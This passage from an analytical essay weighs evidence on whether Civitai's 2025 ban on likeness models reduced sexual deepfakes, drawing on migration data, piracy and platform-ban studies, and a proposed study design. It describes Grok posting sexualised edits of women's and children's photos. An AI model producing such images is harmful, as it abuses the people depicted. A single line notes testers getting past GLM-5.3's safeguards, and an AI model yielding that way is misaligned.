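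The ban may have had a larger effect on new models than on old ones. At the December 2024 rate, users would have added about 28,800 "Celebrity" models to Civitai in a year, nearly as many as the whole collection at the time. The archivists saved existing models but did not replace the supply of new ones. Some makers presumably kept training models and shared them privately, and others may have stopped because they had lost their audience, but nobody knows how many did either.

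### Copying on other sites

Some of the movement began a month before the ban on depicting real people. Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, mainly against extreme sexual content. The next day, Wang and colleagues recorded a burst of copies on a site that archives models from other hosts. Of the harmful models they dated to that month across eight hosts, 62% were on the archive, and 79% of those had appeared there on 24 April, which is almost half of the month's total.

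The mass migration that Wang and colleagues describe was a migration of files. The archive exists to copy other hosts' listings in bulk, and the files behind it that could be traced to Hugging Face were uploaded by only a few hundred accounts. A small organised group could have produced the whole burst while everyone else stayed where they were. The number of new harmful models on Civitai itself barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. The ban on depicting real people came too late in May to affect that comparison much.

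Models can remain available after they disappear from their original host. Of the 8,318 models that Wang and colleagues found through the archive, 997 (12%) had already disappeared from Civitai but were still available. Cui and colleagues studied sexual models linked on 4chan, nearly all of them shared through one archive site, and found that 63% had been deleted from their original host at least once. It makes sense that the second figure is higher, because people have less reason to link to an archive while the original is still online. That figure covers only what one group of determined users shared in early 2026, so it can't be applied to all deleted models.

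Some people could use archived models without downloading any files. One commercial service ran 3,928 of the models in the data from Wang and colleagues for its customers, including about 1,500 listed on the archive. Most of these models depicted invented people or copied fictional characters. But if a service like this offers a banned likeness model, it removes much of the difficulty that the ban created.

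Medeiros and colleagues saw a brief rise in mentions of adapters, models and other resources on 4chan in July and August 2025, which they suggest may reflect displacement from Civitai. Their data begin on 9 June, more than two weeks after the ban, so they have no baseline from before it. Alibaba also released a new version of its Wan video model that July, which would have prompted discussion regardless of the ban.

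### The case for friction

Kamachee and colleagues argue that one company's safeguards still reduce harm in aggregate after another company has released a similar tool, even if a determined person can get around them. They are responding to what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which holds that such safeguards are pointless. They say extra steps put off unskilled people, many of whom are teenagers. Safeguards also keep abusive tools from seeming normal and make it easier for the law to single out people who deliberately evade them.

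The value of a ban depends heavily on whom it deters. A ban achieves little if it deters only curious people who would never have hurt anyone. But much of the abuse in schools comes from students with no technical skill, and small obstacles should affect them more than they affect experienced makers. These students mostly use nudify apps, though, so they probably wouldn't notice if Civitai removed an adapter.

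Kamachee and colleagues support their case with research on pirated films and music. They cite Smith (2023), who found that removing pirate links from search results raises legal sales by 11% to 14%, and Danaher and colleagues (2017), who concluded that ranking pirate sites lower also shifts people towards legal sources.

These findings measure purchases, not piracy. Suppose 100 people buy a film and 300 pirate it. If 12 of the pirates buy it once the links are gone, legal sales rise by 12%, but the other 288 pirates, or 96%, still have not bought it. The sales figures would not show how many of them, if any, gave up on the film.

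Danaher, Smith and Telang studied British court orders that required internet providers to block piracy sites. When providers blocked only The Pirate Bay in 2012, legal viewing did not measurably rise, because people turned to other pirate sites or got around the block. When providers blocked 19 sites in late 2013, former users of those sites increased their use of paid streaming services by 12% on average. Civitai's ban in May 2025 was more like the block on a single site, since Hugging Face remained open to the archivists.

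Pirates also had a lawful way to watch the same film. People who want a sexual image of a particular colleague have no lawful substitute, so some may search harder than a pirate would. A pirate also needs a new file for each film, while an adapter keeps working as long as its owner keeps a compatible base model, so search results matter mainly to people who don't yet have the adapter.

In 2015 Reddit closed several forums for harassment, including one known for abusing fat people and another for abusing Black people. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan et al., 2017) found that more members of these two forums than expected left Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become more hateful.

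This is strong evidence that a ban can change behaviour on the site that imposes it, but weaker evidence about model files. A person who stops posting insults on Reddit has stopped the harmful behaviour, at least there, while a Civitai user who stops uploading likeness models can still use them at home.

**Migration to fringe sites.** In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues studied two Reddit communities that had moved to their own websites, one of Donald Trump's supporters and one of "incels", men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. They report that posts, active users and newcomers all fell after the moves, but that signs of toxicity and radicalisation increased among the Trump supporters.

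The loss of newcomers is probably the most relevant result for model hosts. Someone browsing Civitai for cartoon adapters could come across a likeness model by accident, but is unlikely to find a private archive that way. A smaller community can still do more harm per member, especially if moving leaves it with fewer people who object to abuse.

Several technology companies withdrew services in late 2022 from Kiwi Farms, a forum notorious for organised harassment. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2024) found that the forum had outages for several weeks, then recovered to about half its former activity and traffic. Roughly 87% of casual users left, but half of the core members remained.

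The study can support either side, because the campaign failed to close Kiwi Farms but halved activity there. If users of likeness models behave similarly, bans would mainly drive away casual users and leave a committed group. But every outage interrupted Kiwi Farms members because they needed a working website to meet, while people who have already downloaded adapters can keep using them without one.

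Attack-for-hire websites flood a target with internet traffic for a fee. Police in several countries began seizing their domains in December 2022. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the sites seized in the first round returned, typically within a day. The returning sites had lost 80% to 90% of their visitors, and attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% for six weeks at most. A second round of seizures had very little effect.

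A customer of such a service depends on its machines for every attack, so the service is more like a nudify app or a Space than a downloaded model. But the loss of visitors may carry over to model hosts, because copies called "Test model" lack a familiar address or a recognisable name. The short duration suggests that a month is too soon to judge any ban.

Danaher and Smith, with Zeng, also studied the closure of two large American sites for sex advertisements in 2018. According to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's summary of the results, advertisements and visits rose within months at offshore sites beyond the reach of American law, and the closures had no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women.

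The results for piracy and sex advertising may differ because pirates could turn to legal streaming services, while advertisers turned to sites much like the ones they had lost. The nearest substitute for a likeness model is another copy or an easier tool, so sex advertising is probably the better comparison. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also found no sign that the three sites they studied were removing deepfakes after the Take It Down Act passed the House. Sites did not yet have to remove images, so the study was a weak test of whether enforcement across several sites would work.

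### What Grok added

The case of Grok, the AI system built into the social network X, shows how much ease of use can matter. From late December 2025, users could reply to a woman's photograph with a short request, and Grok would post a sexualised version underneath.

Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used Grok to make 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That averages about 11,400 an hour. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 an hour, from the researcher Genevieve Oh's count for one hour on 8 January 2026. An average can't be higher than the peak, so the two estimates must have used different methods or definitions.

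Even the lower figure is far higher than 4chan's output. Cui and colleagues found an average of 588 sexual images and videos a day on the Adult Requests board. At the rate Oh recorded, Grok would have matched 13 days of the board's output in an hour. But many of the Grok images showed people in bikinis or underwear, whereas the 4chan count covers explicit material. X also has a much larger audience, so the ratio doesn't directly measure the effect of friction.

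The timing is more persuasive. Open-weight tools for making such images had been available for over three years and did not suddenly improve that December. Grok was also already associated with sexual content. In November 2025, before the surge, it accounted for 12.7% of the model mentions that Kamachee and colleagues found on sexual forums on Reddit. The main change was that people could now edit someone else's photograph where they found it. Millions of images followed, which suggests that many people who were willing to make them had not been willing to install software or look for an app.

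Novelty and imitation must have contributed too. The images appeared in public, so everyone who saw one learned about the feature, and some users were probably joining a craze that would have faded anyway. The episode also shows the effect of removing friction, but restoring friction may not reverse that effect. People who have found that they enjoy making such images might look for another tool when the first one stops working. X limited some uses of the feature in January after a public outcry. Counting images on X and rival services before and after those limits, with the same method throughout, would show how many people switched services and how many stopped.

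### Why a ban may come too late

The main argument against relying on bans is that nobody can recall a file once people have downloaded it. Wagner and Cetinic make this point about Civitai, whose early decision to allow likeness models still has effects even though the company reversed it. A forum post does most of its harm where people read it, but Ghosh and colleagues point out that an adapter is a reusable tool that people can share and use long after the request that led to it.

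Archived adapters lose some of their value when users move to an incompatible base model, as many did with Flux, because someone has to train new ones. If a ban discouraged people from training them, the archives would be left with working but increasingly dated files. This benefit would be real but slow, because an old model can still make an image that humiliates someone.

Committed users also adapt. In Medeiros and colleagues' study of 4chan, some experienced users moved their most extreme material to Session, an encrypted messaging app, citing American law. Experienced users wrote 8% of the posts but about a third of those that mentioned Session. Another user said that a well-regarded maker was American and so shared his adapters only by torrent, which passes files directly between users' computers.

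Each of these changes kept the material in circulation but made it harder for a newcomer to get. Most requests in the same study also went unfulfilled, and far fewer people would ask strangers for these images if everyone on the board could easily make them. People can clearly still want the capability without having it, even after they have found a forum devoted to it.

Newer tools are closing that gap, and bans on likeness models can't prevent this. An image editor or a video model such as Wan can start from one photograph of a person, without an adapter for them. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the sexual images and videos on the 4chan board, and 60.3% of the videos alone, showed people who were not celebrities. By contrast, female celebrities were the subjects of 98.6% of the sexual likeness adapters that users linked to.

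Banning likeness models may therefore protect famous women most, while men who target classmates or former partners increasingly use other tools. Cui and colleagues describe a shift from celebrities to ordinary people, noting that only 4.7% of targets in earlier research were not celebrities. The technology has changed, but the size of the shift in targets is uncertain because some of the difference comes from where researchers looked. Mr. Deepfakes restricted its videos to celebrities, and 4chan had no such rule.

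Likeness models still matter because they can produce a person in any pose without a suitable starting photograph. Banning them remains useful, but a ban now covers a smaller part of the problem than it would have in 2023.

The most popular tools are websites, not model files. 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* describes an Institute for Strategic Dialogue analysis of 31 websites that make sexual deepfakes, which together received 21 million visits a month. Such tools appeared in the first 20 results of ordinary searches on Google, Yahoo and Bing. The institute concludes that takedowns can't be the only response and also calls for stronger safeguards in search engines. Evidence from piracy suggests that removing these sites from search results might do more to reduce casual abuse than deleting additional adapters.

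### Does one more model make a difference?

Supporters of open-weight models often ask about marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) develop the idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, arguing that assessors should compare an open model with existing technology, such as closed models and web search, rather than with a world where nobody has the capability.

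This is a sensible test, and its answer depends on the model:

- Another copy of a famous actor's adapter adds very little when dozens are already online.
- The only adapter of a private person may add a great deal, unless an editor that needs one photograph can do the same job.
- An altered language model adds less if people can easily get past the original's safeguards, as testers did with GLM-5.3.
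- A base model that is much better than its predecessors can add more than thousands of adapters, because every later variant benefits from it.

The test is misleading if every host applies it separately. Suppose 50 hosts have the same harmful model. Each can truthfully say that deleting its copy would change almost nothing, because 49 would remain. If all 50 reason this way, the model stays on every host, even though it would be much harder to find if they all deleted it. Kamachee and colleagues make a similar point when they call the cat-out-of-the-bag argument an excuse for a race to the bottom.

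Hosts also differ greatly in reach. Civitai had far more likeness models, and far more people browsing them, than any other known host. Removing them could greatly affect casual users even while the same files existed elsewhere. A small archive that took down its copies would make less difference until the others did the same.

The argument about marginal risk is most useful as a reason to require evidence from hosts and governments that a restriction prevents harm that would otherwise happen. That evidence matters because restrictions also affect lawful work. Kamachee and colleagues accept that open-weight models have large benefits, including for safety research, and they do not argue for banning powerful ones. But proof is missing on both sides, and nobody has shown that Civitai's likeness models added little to what people could do without them.

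### A study that could settle it

A convincing study would have to start before the ban. Suppose a large host decided to remove 30,000 likeness models and gave researchers six months' notice. The researchers could record each file's hash, its downloads and how easily people could find it elsewhere. They could also upload harmless adapters of invented faces and later check which ones archivists had copied.

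The host could then run an experiment by randomizing the order of removal. Reviewing 30,000 models takes time, so some would stay up for a few weeks anyway. The host could put the people depicted in random order and remove every model of one person before moving to the next. Models of children or private individuals, and any model that someone had complained about, would have to be removed immediately and excluded from the experiment.

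Randomising by the person depicted matters because a user who loses one model of an actor can download another of her. Researchers could compare the number of new sexual images of people whose models were removed early with the number for people whose models were removed late. If the first group had fewer, the removals would have protected them, but the comparison would exaggerate the benefit if users had switched to people in the second group. The study would therefore also need to track the total number of images across many sites, using a comparison like the one Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro built from other kinds of pornography.

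Ecologists have a method for counting animals they can't see, and it could help with hidden copies. Researchers would collect deleted models from two separate places and count how many appeared in both. If they found 2,000 in one place and 1,500 in the other, with 600 in common, the estimated number still in circulation would be:

2,000 × 1,500 ÷ 600 = 5,000

These numbers are invented, and the method assumes the two collections are independent. If archivists copied from each other, their collections would have more models in common, and the estimate would be too low. The method would also miss models that never left one person's computer, but those do less to spread the capability.

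Researchers would need surveys to measure users and victims. They could ask adults anonymously whether they had tried to make such images, which tool they had used and whether they had given up. School surveys could cover victims, provided the questions stayed the same each time. Hawkins and colleagues cite a figure of 15% for American high school students who had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, while 404 Media gives 40% for students who knew of an explicit one. A gap that large between published figures could easily hide the effect of a ban.

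The study should run for at least a year after the removals, since the seizures of attack-for-hire sites seemed to work for a few weeks and then stopped working. It must also record new base models and changes to popular apps, because either could have a larger effect than the ban. Ding and colleagues have proposed a shared database to track the technologies they mapped. With several years of such records, researchers could make a reasonable estimate even when a host gave no warning.
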